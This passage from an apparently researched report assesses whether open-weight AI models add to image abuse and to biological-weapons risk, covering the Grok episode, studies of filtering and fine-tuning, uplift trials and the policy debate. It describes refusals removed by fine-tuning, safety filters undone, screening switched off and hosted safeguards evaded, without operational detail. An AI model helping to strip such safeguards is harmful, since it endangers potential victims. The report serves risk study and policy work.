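Several countries banned Grok, as SpaceDaily reported, and others opened investigations. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and a week later began a formal investigation into whether X had done enough to stop the images spreading. The European Commission followed on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator on 3 February. That day Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok service. Britain's Online Safety Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one user unless they are pornographic, in which case it requires only age checks.

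These investigations have moved much more slowly than X did. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content but had still made no finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission had not reached a decision by early December either. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item".

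The episode shows that very large-scale abuse does not require open weights. xAI could have filtered requests and images before the surge, as OpenAI had done in 2022. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. But because Grok was hosted, X could cut the number of images within days of deciding to. No company can do that with Stable Diffusion.

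### What open release adds

Open release gives abusers more privacy. Outsiders could count only the images that Grok posted in public, but xAI could also count the images people made in the app and identify who made them. Nobody can do this for an open model running on a home computer. Open release also makes the tools last longer, since the altered versions of Stable Diffusion that users share don't depend on any company staying in business.

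Third, open weights let users make custom models of a particular person without a provider's permission. Some hosted services now adapt models to an individual too, but they can refuse to. The advantage is smaller for cruder fakes, since Grok could put a stranger in a bikini from a single photograph.

Many people who depend on open models never download one. Kamachee and colleagues describe dozens of "nudifier" apps and websites that run altered open models for customers with no technical skill. They cite a count by the research company Graphika, which found that 34 providers of such services attracted more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. To the customer, this looks like a hosted service, but the operator did not have to build a model or accept another company's rules. The operator can keep records and block users, but it has little reason to because its business is making fake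 nude images of people.

For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that deepfake pornography depicts or is associated with 50 members, 46 of them women. Manipulated images of only eight members were live, while another 22 members appeared on pages that put links to nudifier apps beside their biographies or portraits. Shultz and colleagues say that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, and they want European rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models. Their search did not identify the software used to make the images, so it supports their claim about small sites much better than their proposal on open-weight models.

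None of this evidence shows what share of the abuse would disappear without open models. Custom models of known victims and the most extreme CSAM probably depend most on open release, because major hosted providers prohibit both and could trace them to an account. Images that undress someone in a single photograph depend on it much less, since any hosted provider willing to allow them can produce them. Open release does not explain the demand for such images, or why the great majority of their targets are women and girls.

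### Can safeguards reduce abuse from open models?

If part of the problem lies in how developers build open models, they could reduce it without withholding the weights. Stability AI tried this in November 2022 with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was also open but trained on data filtered to remove adult content. Kamachee and colleagues counted what people had made with each version of Stable Diffusion on Civitai. The last column of the table gives the number of sexual models per 100 other models users had adapted from the same version.

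| Version | Sexual content in training data | Results for three sexual search terms | Models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | Little filtering | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x (from November 2022) | Filtered | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| XL (July 2023) | Not disclosed | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

Sexual use of version 2 almost disappeared, but so did every other use. The ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual models based on version 1 and only about 930 based on version 2. Most users stayed with version 1 rather than switch to the filtered version. One user wrote on Reddit that people had abandoned version 2 because it could not produce sexual content, while others complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. Among those who did adapt version 2, the proportion of sexual models fell by more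 than half, though changes other than the filtering may have contributed. After the backlash, Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on sexual content for the XL version, and sexual use rose again.

Filtering can also be too weak to make a difference. The developer of the most popular video model family in Kamachee and colleagues' study had reported, in one sentence without details, that it filtered inappropriate material from all its training data. Only one of the other nine developers mentioned such filtering, and only by email. None of the ten reported testing whether fine-tuning would undo its safeguards.

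Child protection groups also recommend keeping pictures of children out of any training data that includes adult sexual content, so that a model cannot combine the two. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether this would work in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They first compared more than 20 automatic methods of finding children in image collections. The best method found 94% of the children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions of images, and wrongly flagged 35% of the images without a child.

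They then trained image generators on two collections, with and without the filter. Because they could not lawfully or ethically try to make CSAM, they tested whether the models could produce a child wearing glasses, and asked human raters to judge the results. The filtered models were worse at this, but still needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of producing at least one such image. The children in their images also looked about seven years older on average. After fine-tuning, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones, and most of the age difference disappeared. The filter made no measurable difference once the researchers had adapted a model to a particular child.

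Even a perfect filter would probably fail against fine-tuning. Creţu and colleagues simulated one with a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion's release, so the model could not have seen it in training. The model could not draw the character on request, but after fine-tuning it did so in 87 of 100 attempts. They conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open ones. Filtering can also impair harmless uses, and one filtered model had trouble drawing playgrounds. However, the study used glasses as a substitute for sexual content, and because glasses appear in many innocent pictures of children, a model may find that combination easier to produce. The conclusion about open models also applies only to people willing to fine-tune them, which many users will never attempt.

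The most favourable results come from a developer. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes tests of FLUX.2, a family of open image models. Before releasing them, the company filtered the training data and then trained the models further to suppress abusive images. An outside firm, Cinder, tried nearly 4,000 requests for CSAM or non-consensual intimate images, some with a photograph to alter. Black Forest Labs reports that its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models, and that the further training removed between 77% and 98% of the vulnerabilities in earlier versions.

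Black Forest Labs both chose the tests and published the results. It gave failure rates only relative to the worst model, so readers can't tell how often FLUX.2 still produced an abusive image. If a hypothetical model produces an abusive image in 25% of attempts, and attempts are independent, a user needs 11 attempts for a 95% chance of getting one. A tenfold reduction, to 2.5%, raises this to 119 attempts. That would discourage many casual users, but someone running the model at home can keep trying without anyone noticing.

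The company acknowledges that the tests also left out fine-tuning. It expects its safeguards to raise the skill, data and computing power that an abuser would need. Kamachee and colleagues' review of research on removing abilities from finished image models offers some support for this. Most such methods are brittle, but one from 2025 withstood 2,500 steps of further training on sexual images while the model could still learn from harmless ones. Nobody has shown that this would stop the people who already make and trade custom models.

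Kamachee and colleagues argue that imperfect safeguards are still worthwhile because many people who make sexual fakes are teenagers with little skill. They compare this to online piracy, where removing links from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find free copies. The comparison is reasonable for a pupil who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate, but much less so for offenders on the forums that the IWF monitors. Older models also limit what safeguards on new ones can achieve. Anyone who finds FLUX.2 too restrictive can go back to Stable Diffusion 1.5, so safeguards on a new model reduce abuse mainly when the model can do something that older ones can't, as was true of the first convincing video models.

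## What is the evidence that open language models could help cause a biological attack?

The closest recorded case to an AI-assisted biological attack is a plot that Indian police stopped before it hurt anyone. In November 2025 they arrested a 35-year-old doctor whom they suspected of preparing ricin, a lethal toxin, for the Islamic State group, according to Deccan Chronicle's *NIA Charges Three in ISIS Bioterror Plot*. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that a lead investigator said the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency charged the doctor and two other men with conspiring to poison people in public places (News On AIR, *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot*, 2026).

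The chatbots seem to have contributed little. Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) finds that the doctor followed detailed instructions from a human handler and used ChatGPT and search engines for research. Based on public reports, OpenAI believed the doctor had looked for information already available online. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* reports that police did not yet know how pure the toxin was or how the group planned to use it. Ricin cannot spread from person to person, so it is far less dangerous than a pandemic virus. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties.

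Extremists already use AI to plan other kinds of attack. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026) identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also cites interviews in which Boko Haram militants described using chatbots to make their explosives more powerful. This is good evidence that violent groups will ask chatbots for help with familiar weapons, but weaker evidence about biological weapons, which terrorists have seldom used. The New York Times counts a few dozen fairly small biological attacks worldwide since 1970, including the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

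Hundreds of users have asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons since the summer of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report anyone to the authorities, so it is unclear how many users were serious rather than curious.

The scientists whom Anthropic blocked in 2026 are harder to judge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which researchers, some of them linked to state or military institutions, used Claude for work that could lead to medicines or weapons. They had evaded the company's ban on users in their countries. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, it judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help with planning and data analysis.

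Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. But Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

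All of these cases involve hosted models, partly because only hosted providers can see what their users ask. The lack of known cases involving open models is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used one in this way. One service that Anthropic investigated had begun using another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse, though Anthropic does not identify that model as open-weight.

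### Early experiments

Researchers began testing open-weight models for this danger in 2023. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which participants posed as attackers who wanted to obtain a virus that had once caused a pandemic. They used two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. The original usually refused to help. The other, which the researchers had fine-tuned to remove its refusals, gave some participants nearly all the key information they would have needed.

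The experiment showed how easily someone could remove an open model's refusals. It had no comparison group with access to only the internet, so it did not show that the model helped people more than the internet alone would have.

Two studies published in January 2024 included a comparison group without a language model. In one, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, a US research institute, had small teams plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts then judged how workable the plans were. Average scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. The models' refusals frustrated some participants, so the study may have understated what a model without safeguards could do.

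OpenAI avoided this problem in its study by giving biologists a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. The company gave 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students written tasks about creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies were small enough to miss a moderate effect, and both assessed written work rather than laboratory ability.

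### The laboratory trial and the computer-based study

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of novices in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used does not cause disease. They had goals but no written procedures, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

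A random half of the participants could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate programs that normally screen for dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). But so few people finished that the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The result is consistent with the models doing anything from cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

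People who had the models did better on most of the smaller measures, including four of the five tasks and 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range for that ratio is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect.

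*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. The study covered 57 novices recruited by Scale AI, which tests AI models and supplies their training data, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Ten had no scientific background and answered difficult written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one longer task under one of those conditions.

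Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts had also taken four of the tests using only the internet, and the novices with models outscored them on three. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

The size of this effect is uncertain, though even half the reported gain would be substantial. Ten people answered all the written questions, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. Zhang and colleagues describe the largest gain on any single test as roughly fourfold, so the overall figure of 4.16 is probably not a simple ratio of average scores.

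The two results are compatible because a written question requires only a correct answer, while laboratory work requires someone to carry out that answer by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and repeat the work over several days. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model. The models also gave many participants incorrect genetic sequences and materials for one task, errors that a novice had little chance of spotting.

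A study of a long procedure can also miss a real improvement in one part of it. Suppose a procedure has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each. About 3% of novices will finish. If a model guarantees success at one step, about 6% will. In groups of 77, that means about five people finish instead of two or three, a difference that chance could easily produce. Hong and colleagues' main result is therefore good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence that they gave no help.

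Both studies used hosted models, but a hosted model with its screening programs switched off is a reasonable substitute for an equally capable open-weight model, since users of an open-weight model can remove such programs themselves.

### Tests of open-weight models

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to test what an attacker might turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) compares the fine-tuned versions with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with open-weight models from other developers.

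Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high biological risk. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues concluded that it did not substantially advance their capabilities. OpenAI cited the results as part of its reason for releasing the model.

This was a more realistic test of an open-weight model than testing only the published version, because it accounted for fine-tuning. It also addressed marginal risk by comparing the model with what people could already use. The model could still be harmful despite scoring below o3, since o3 was one of the models that helped the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study. OpenAI measured the model's own performance and did not test whether people who used it could do more in a laboratory.

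Other developers have published assessments of weaker or more specialised models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of an open-weight programming model from Meta, covering its biological knowledge and its ability to plan and correct experiments. It concludes that open release was unlikely to increase the risk of a catastrophe, either from less skilled people making medium-impact weapons or from highly skilled people making high-impact ones.

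Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, covers biological weapons in its safety assessment of the company's first open-weight model. It reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests of all kinds, though fine-tuning can undo this. On one test, Reflection AI describes Beam as only approaching Qwen 3.8-Max, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so an assessment of Beam cannot settle how dangerous the strongest open-weight models are. OpenAI, Meta and Reflection AI were also all assessing models they wanted to release.

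Hosted models now do extremely well on written tests of biology. SecureBio's virology test asks how to solve practical problems in the laboratory. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test.

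It is less clear how soon open-weight models will reach the same level. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) reports an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted models by about four months since January. If the same gap applied to virology, an open-weight model would match GPT-5.5's score by about August 2026. But Epoch AI measured general ability, and the AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months was for hacking.

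The gap between open and proprietary models could be wider in biology, because developers of open models can filter biology out of the training data. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, predicts that gaps in biological data will widen the divide between open and proprietary AI.

It could also be narrower, because some developers train their models on answers from hosted ones. Anthropic reports that Alibaba and Moonshot, two Chinese companies that publish open-weight models, used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for this purpose. Anthropic also found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the answers contain little biology. The hosted model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic competes with both companies and gives no figures for the gain in biological ability.

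### Reasons to think the tests understate the risk

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in a December 2025 RAND report that safety assessments wrongly treat the need for hands-on experience as a barrier that text cannot overcome. They cited people who had done complex technical work without formal training, such as the far-right terrorist who built a bomb in Norway in 2011. They then questioned models released in 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1, and judged that the answers could guide a user through producing a virus. Futurism quotes their conclusion that such models "can meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development".

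Brent and McKelvey assessed the models' instructions without having novices follow them. In the Active Site trial, novices did try to turn such help into laboratory work, and very few finished. That counts against the claim that good instructions are enough. But the trial lasted only eight weeks, and a determined attacker could practise for much longer. The people with models had also got further on average by the end than those without, so more time might have produced a larger difference.

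The evidence is also going out of date quickly. Both human studies published in 2026 used models from 2025, when novices often failed to get the best results from them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often scored higher than the people using them. Novices could therefore gain more by learning when to rely on a model, even if the model did not improve.

AI agents may reduce the need for that skill. An agent carries out multi-step tasks by itself, often using other software. Some can operate specialised biological tools, such as programs that design proteins. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry body for leading AI companies, warns that agents combined with these tools may have abilities that do not appear when developers test each part separately. If so, a low score for an open-weight language model tested alone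 could be misleading, since users can connect the model to any tool they like.

People who already have laboratory skills may gain the most. SecureBio judged that GPT-5.5's refusals probably limited how much it helped novices, but that its high-level advice might still help experienced users find the main obstacles in their work. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in a high-security US laboratory, told The New York Times that experienced groups often have less trouble making a virus than turning it into a weapon. Kuhn thought some of the logistical advice chatbots had given could help them do the latter.

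Anthropic had people with doctorates in biology write plans for a catastrophic scenario. According to its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model, the plans scored 0.64 out of 1 when the writers had the model and 0.37 when they had only the internet, but even the best plan was not fully workable. Active Site's participants were all novices, so its study did not measure how much a model would help a trained biologist in the laboratory.

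### Reasons to think the tests overstate the risk

Even with a model that scores high on a biology test, a user needs materials, equipment, a place to work and enough practice at delicate procedures to make a weapon. NTI still considers the gap between what AI can do on a computer and what happens in a laboratory to be a significant constraint. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared making a virus to reassembling a Swiss watch and doubted that a do-it-yourselfer could manage it.

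Some of the most alarming examples come from experts who put questions to the models. One scientist asked a Google system for a protocol to make a virus that had caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words of instructions. The scientist thought the instructions could significantly help someone with malicious intent, but found that they were not entirely accurate. A novice may lose weeks to mistakes that an expert could correct. Experts also know which questions to ask, so they may get more useful answers than most people would.

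The companies defend their models partly by arguing that the information is already public. Google said this about some of the Gemini conversations that The New York Times had obtained, and OpenAI said the same about the Indian doctor's questions. This is a fair objection to any test without an internet-only group, but it cannot explain the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose comparison group could search the internet and still did much worse. A model can help by finding, combining and explaining facts that are all public.

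Very few people want to kill at random on a large scale, and most of those who do choose simpler weapons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney worried intensely about chemical or biological terrorism, and in 2003 a militant Saudi cleric issued a religious ruling approving the use of such weapons against American civilians. No biological attack on the feared scale followed. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, calls the record of such fears "a history of hype". Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the most serious warnings about AI also rest on limited evidence and theoretical problems.

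But past failures are only partly reassuring. A model that supplies some of the ability to carry out an attack could matter a great deal if would-be attackers failed because they lacked that ability, though better models will change little if they lacked the desire. The ricin cases suggest that attackers lacked ability, since GNET attributes the absence of mass casualties to crude preparations of very low purity.

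The need for practical skill is a much bigger obstacle for novices than for trained biologists. Trained biologists are far fewer, and hardly any would want to carry out an attack, but those who did would already have the skills that most of Active Site's participants lacked. Open weights would let them seek a model's help without a company noticing. The safeguards on hosted models offer less protection against such people than they appear to, because legitimate research can look the same as preparation for a weapon. In two of Anthropic's five cases, its filters let most of the work through, and the company banned the accounts for breaking its rules on location.

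## How did each harm figure in arguments about releasing models?

Before ChatGPT existed, an American politician was already arguing that image abuse justified restricting open models. Biological weapons became prominent in arguments about language models during 2023. By 2025, leading AI companies' safety policies and the first American state laws on advanced models covered biological weapons but not image abuse.

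Disinformation figured in arguments about releasing models before image abuse or biological attacks did. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages from February to November, mainly because it feared that people would use the model to spread falsehoods on a large scale. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* reports that the company found no evidence of misuse during those months.

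### Eshoo's two letters

In September 2022, a month after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's weights, Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, wrote to the president's national security adviser and the head of the White House science office. In the letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, she urged them to use any powers they had, including export controls, to respond to this "unsafe release".

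Eshoo cited AI-generated pictures of violently beaten Asian women, and pornography on 4chan that sometimes showed real people. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, had told users who wanted to make sexual or offensive images to do it on their own graphics cards. Eshoo thought people had probably already made pornographic images of real children in this way, but acknowledged that nobody could know how many, because they were using private computers. About a year later, the IWF found nearly 3,000 criminal AI images on a single forum.

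Under export controls, a company needs a licence to send certain goods or technical data to foreigners. Eshoo pointed out that the US already controlled some information with both peaceful and harmful uses, and compared AI models to nuclear materials. Her proposal to use these controls came too late for Stable Diffusion, since people all over the world had copies, but it might have discouraged the next such release. Export controls would not have stopped an American teenager from making fake nudes of a classmate. The government never imposed them on Stable Diffusion.

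On 18 October, Eshoo wrote to the same two offices about biology. DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP on AI* reports that she cited the Stable Diffusion letter as a warning that models released without proper safeguards can cause real harm. She argued that the risk was particularly acute in biosecurity because someone could repurpose a drug-discovery model to design lethal molecules. Her concern was with specialised scientific software, and OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT until six weeks later.

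Eshoo later introduced a bill on AI and biosecurity with Representative Dan Crenshaw, a Republican. In a statement on Vote Smart, she warned that without safeguards AI could help people create new lethal agents or bring back some of history's worst pathogens. In her letters, the abuse of Stable Diffusion made the fear about biology more credible.

The first letter soon drew a reply from Ryan Khurana, chief of staff at the generative AI company WOMBO.ai, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). Khurana argued that every general-purpose tool has harmful uses and that the law should punish people who misuse one, as it does with Photoshop, instead of restricting the tool in advance. The US constitution also protects much offensive and pornographic speech. Open release showed that small companies could afford to work with advanced AI,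 and Khurana thought early regulation would put that at risk.

Khurana was right that Stable Diffusion had many legitimate uses. But punishing the person responsible requires finding them, and Eshoo had complained that nobody could see what people did with the model at home. Khurana did not respond to the warning about images of children. One of the examples also gives the argument little support. The many new products that had appeared within two months ran on Stability AI's hosted service, which filtered harmful content, so they did not depend on open weights.

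OpenAI had guarded DALL-E 2 carefully, but had also shown that such a model was possible and described much of its method. Less than five months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model with far weaker protections. That autumn, some AI safety researchers argued that even people who cared little about fake pornography should worry that the same thing would happen with a more dangerous system. A critic objected that anyone could already paste a face onto a pornographic photograph, and asked for evidence that Stable Diffusion made this easier. The researchers replied that people could now adapt the model to an individual with three to five pictures and no special skill. They were already arguing about marginal risk, more than a year before Kapoor and colleagues proposed a test for it.

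### From LLaMA to pandemic viruses

In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA, a language model, and within days someone had put the weights on BitTorrent. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk. They argued that open models make the abuse of AI worse and cited the precedent of Stable Diffusion, which people had used to make violent and sexual images, including pornographic deepfakes of real people (U.S. Senate, 2023).

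The senators wrote that women feature in such deepfakes 96% of the time, but according to the headline of the article they cited, 96% is the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. This mistake does not affect their main argument that companies can update a centralised model when people abuse it, but cannot update copies that people have downloaded.

They mostly feared that LLaMA itself would be used for ordinary crime, and listed spam, fraud, malware, harassment and obscene material involving children. They did not mention biological weapons. They complained that LLaMA would write a note in which a scammer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. They also asked Meta whether it had any guidelines for deciding when a model was too capable to release.

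Two research papers that autumn focused on much larger harms. In September 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, argued that some models likely to appear soon could be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They accepted that open release had usually done more good than harm, but they were concerned about the extreme risks that more capable models might pose in the future. They discussed biological and chemical weapons alongside cyberattacks, scams and disinformation.

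Gopal and colleagues, who had tested Llama 2 with its refusals removed, gave priority to biological risk. They concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would enable more people to obtain pandemic viruses, however well the developer had safeguarded the models. They proposed making developers legally liable and using insurance to price the risk. Like Eshoo and the senators, they based their argument on the fact that users can remove an open model's safeguards and the developer can't take the model back. But the harm they feared was far greater than that of a fake photograph, because a single pandemic could kill millions of people.

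### How Kapoor and colleagues scored the evidence

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues examined how well existing research supported each of these fears. They graded one study for each of seven kinds of misuse, giving it full, partial or no credit on the six steps in their method: the threat, the existing risk, existing defences, evidence of added risk, the ease of defending against it, and stated assumptions.

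| Kind of misuse | Full credit | Partial credit | No credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Voice-cloning scams | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Disinformation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NCII | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Targeted email scams | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Biological weapons | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Hacking | 0 | 3 | 3 |

For the CSAM study, published in June 2023, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff measured how common computer-generated material already was on abuse forums and described the laws and hash lists that protected children. As evidence of added risk, they showed that most of the computer-generated material came from versions of Stable Diffusion and that users had switched off the watermark meant to identify its images. They also assessed possible new defences and explained their weaknesses.

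The study of biological weapons, by Gopal and colleagues, got full credit only for describing the threat that people without training could obtain and make pandemic viruses. It got partial credit for existing defences because it mentioned some obstacles, such as how few people can assemble an influenza virus, but not others, such as controls on buying materials. Gopal and colleagues had no comparison group using only the internet, and they did not analyse what people could get out of a hosted model by evading its safeguards. They proposed liability and insurance without evidence that either would work.

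The scores measure how complete seven studies were, and Kapoor and colleagues note that a low score does not mean the risk is low. The hacking section of Seger and colleagues' paper got no full marks, but it was a small part of a broad argument, and Seger and colleagues had not set out to measure anything. In biology, the two studies from January 2024 that included an internet-only group would have scored better on evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues did not score them, but cite both in a footnote as evidence that language models did not significantly increase access to the relevant information.

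The test also suits harms that have already happened, because researchers can find abusive images and work out which model made them, but a study of biological risk has to rely on experiments and argument. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this by accepting reasons why a hypothetical case should apply to the real world, but those reasons will nearly always be easier to dispute than a count of images. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, and so had an interest in a high standard of proof. The paper's finding on CSAM counts against open models, so that interest makes it more persuasive.

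They then applied the test themselves to digitally altered NCII and to software that searches for security flaws. They judged that open models added little risk in the search for security flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools, but found that open models added considerable risk for NCII and that effective defences against it would be hard to build.

Even so, they did not conclude that developers should keep image models closed. Many of these models can run on a phone or a laptop, and they thought it was generally not feasible to stop the models from spreading. In their view, restrictions on release could therefore do little about NCII, the best-evidenced harm in their survey, at least for the kinds of model already in circulation. They recommended action against models adapted specifically to make NCII, and against the distribution of the images.

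### The objection that small risks add up

Bengio and colleagues raise the main difficulty with judging each release by the risk it adds: many acceptable increases can add up to an unacceptable total. Suppose the chance of a certain kind of attack is 1% a year, and each new open model raises it by a tenth of its current level. An increase from 1% to 1.1% may seem tolerable. After 20 releases, the chance is about 6.7%, even though every developer could truthfully say that its model had raised the risk by only a tenth.

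One solution is to compare every model with the technology of a fixed date. Kapoor and colleagues' test allows this because analysts can choose a baseline other than the present. OpenAI does something similar in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the risks that require extra protection. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives meaningful help to people with only basic technical training, compared with the tools available in 2021. Later models, open or hosted, do not change that baseline. But OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, which could bring the problem back.

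A fixed baseline has a drawback too, because it can overstate what a single release changes. A new image generator greatly increases people's ability to make sexual fakes compared with the tools of 2021, but it may add very little to what they can do with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which anyone can still find. The 2021 comparison is better for judging open release as a whole, while the present-day comparison is better for predicting the effect of one decision. People who use different baselines can therefore disagree about a release while agreeing on all the facts.

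The objection applies to both harms, but for images the accumulation has already happened. Stable Diffusion, the tools for adapting it to depict a particular person, and the first convincing open video models each made new kinds of abuse possible. In biology, nobody has measured how much successive open models contribute, so the 6.7% above only illustrates how such a total could grow.

### What the US government concluded in 2024

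President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. NTIA, part of that department, published the report in July 2024 and took its definition of marginal risk from Kapoor and colleagues. In the chapter *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, NTIA found that open models had increased the risk of CSAM and NCII beyond what hosted models and existing technology already allowed. It based this finding on how many such images people could now make and how quickly, and said that most AI-generated CSAM and NCII came from open models.

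NTIA acknowledged that hosted models could also be abused. People had used one to make the sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread online in early 2024. But NTIA considered hosted providers better able to prevent abuse. It also warned that the legal system for investigating CSAM could not handle the increase.

In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA nevertheless advised the government not to restrict the wide availability of model weights at that time. It concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It preferred that officials monitor the models and build the capacity to respond if the risks grew.

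The report did not recommend restrictions on account of biological weapons either. NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* listed open questions about both harms. The agency did not know how much open weights made it easier to produce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or how to weigh that risk against the spread of CSAM and NCII. Johns Hopkins University had told the agency that export controls on biologically capable open models were not yet justified, but that the government should prepare them in case they became necessary. Eshoo had asked for export controls on Stable Diffusion less than two years earlier.

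The report's scope did favour biology, however. Under the executive order, it was to cover "dual-use foundation models", defined partly by their size and partly by their potential to threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. NTIA applied a minimum of 10 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million, and the largest version at the time had about three billion. NTIA noted that no open image generator then exceeded the minimum, and that it had to extrapolate from smaller models. Even if NTIA had recommended restricting every model within its scope, people could have kept releasing the image generators that offenders were using.

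### What company policies and state laws count

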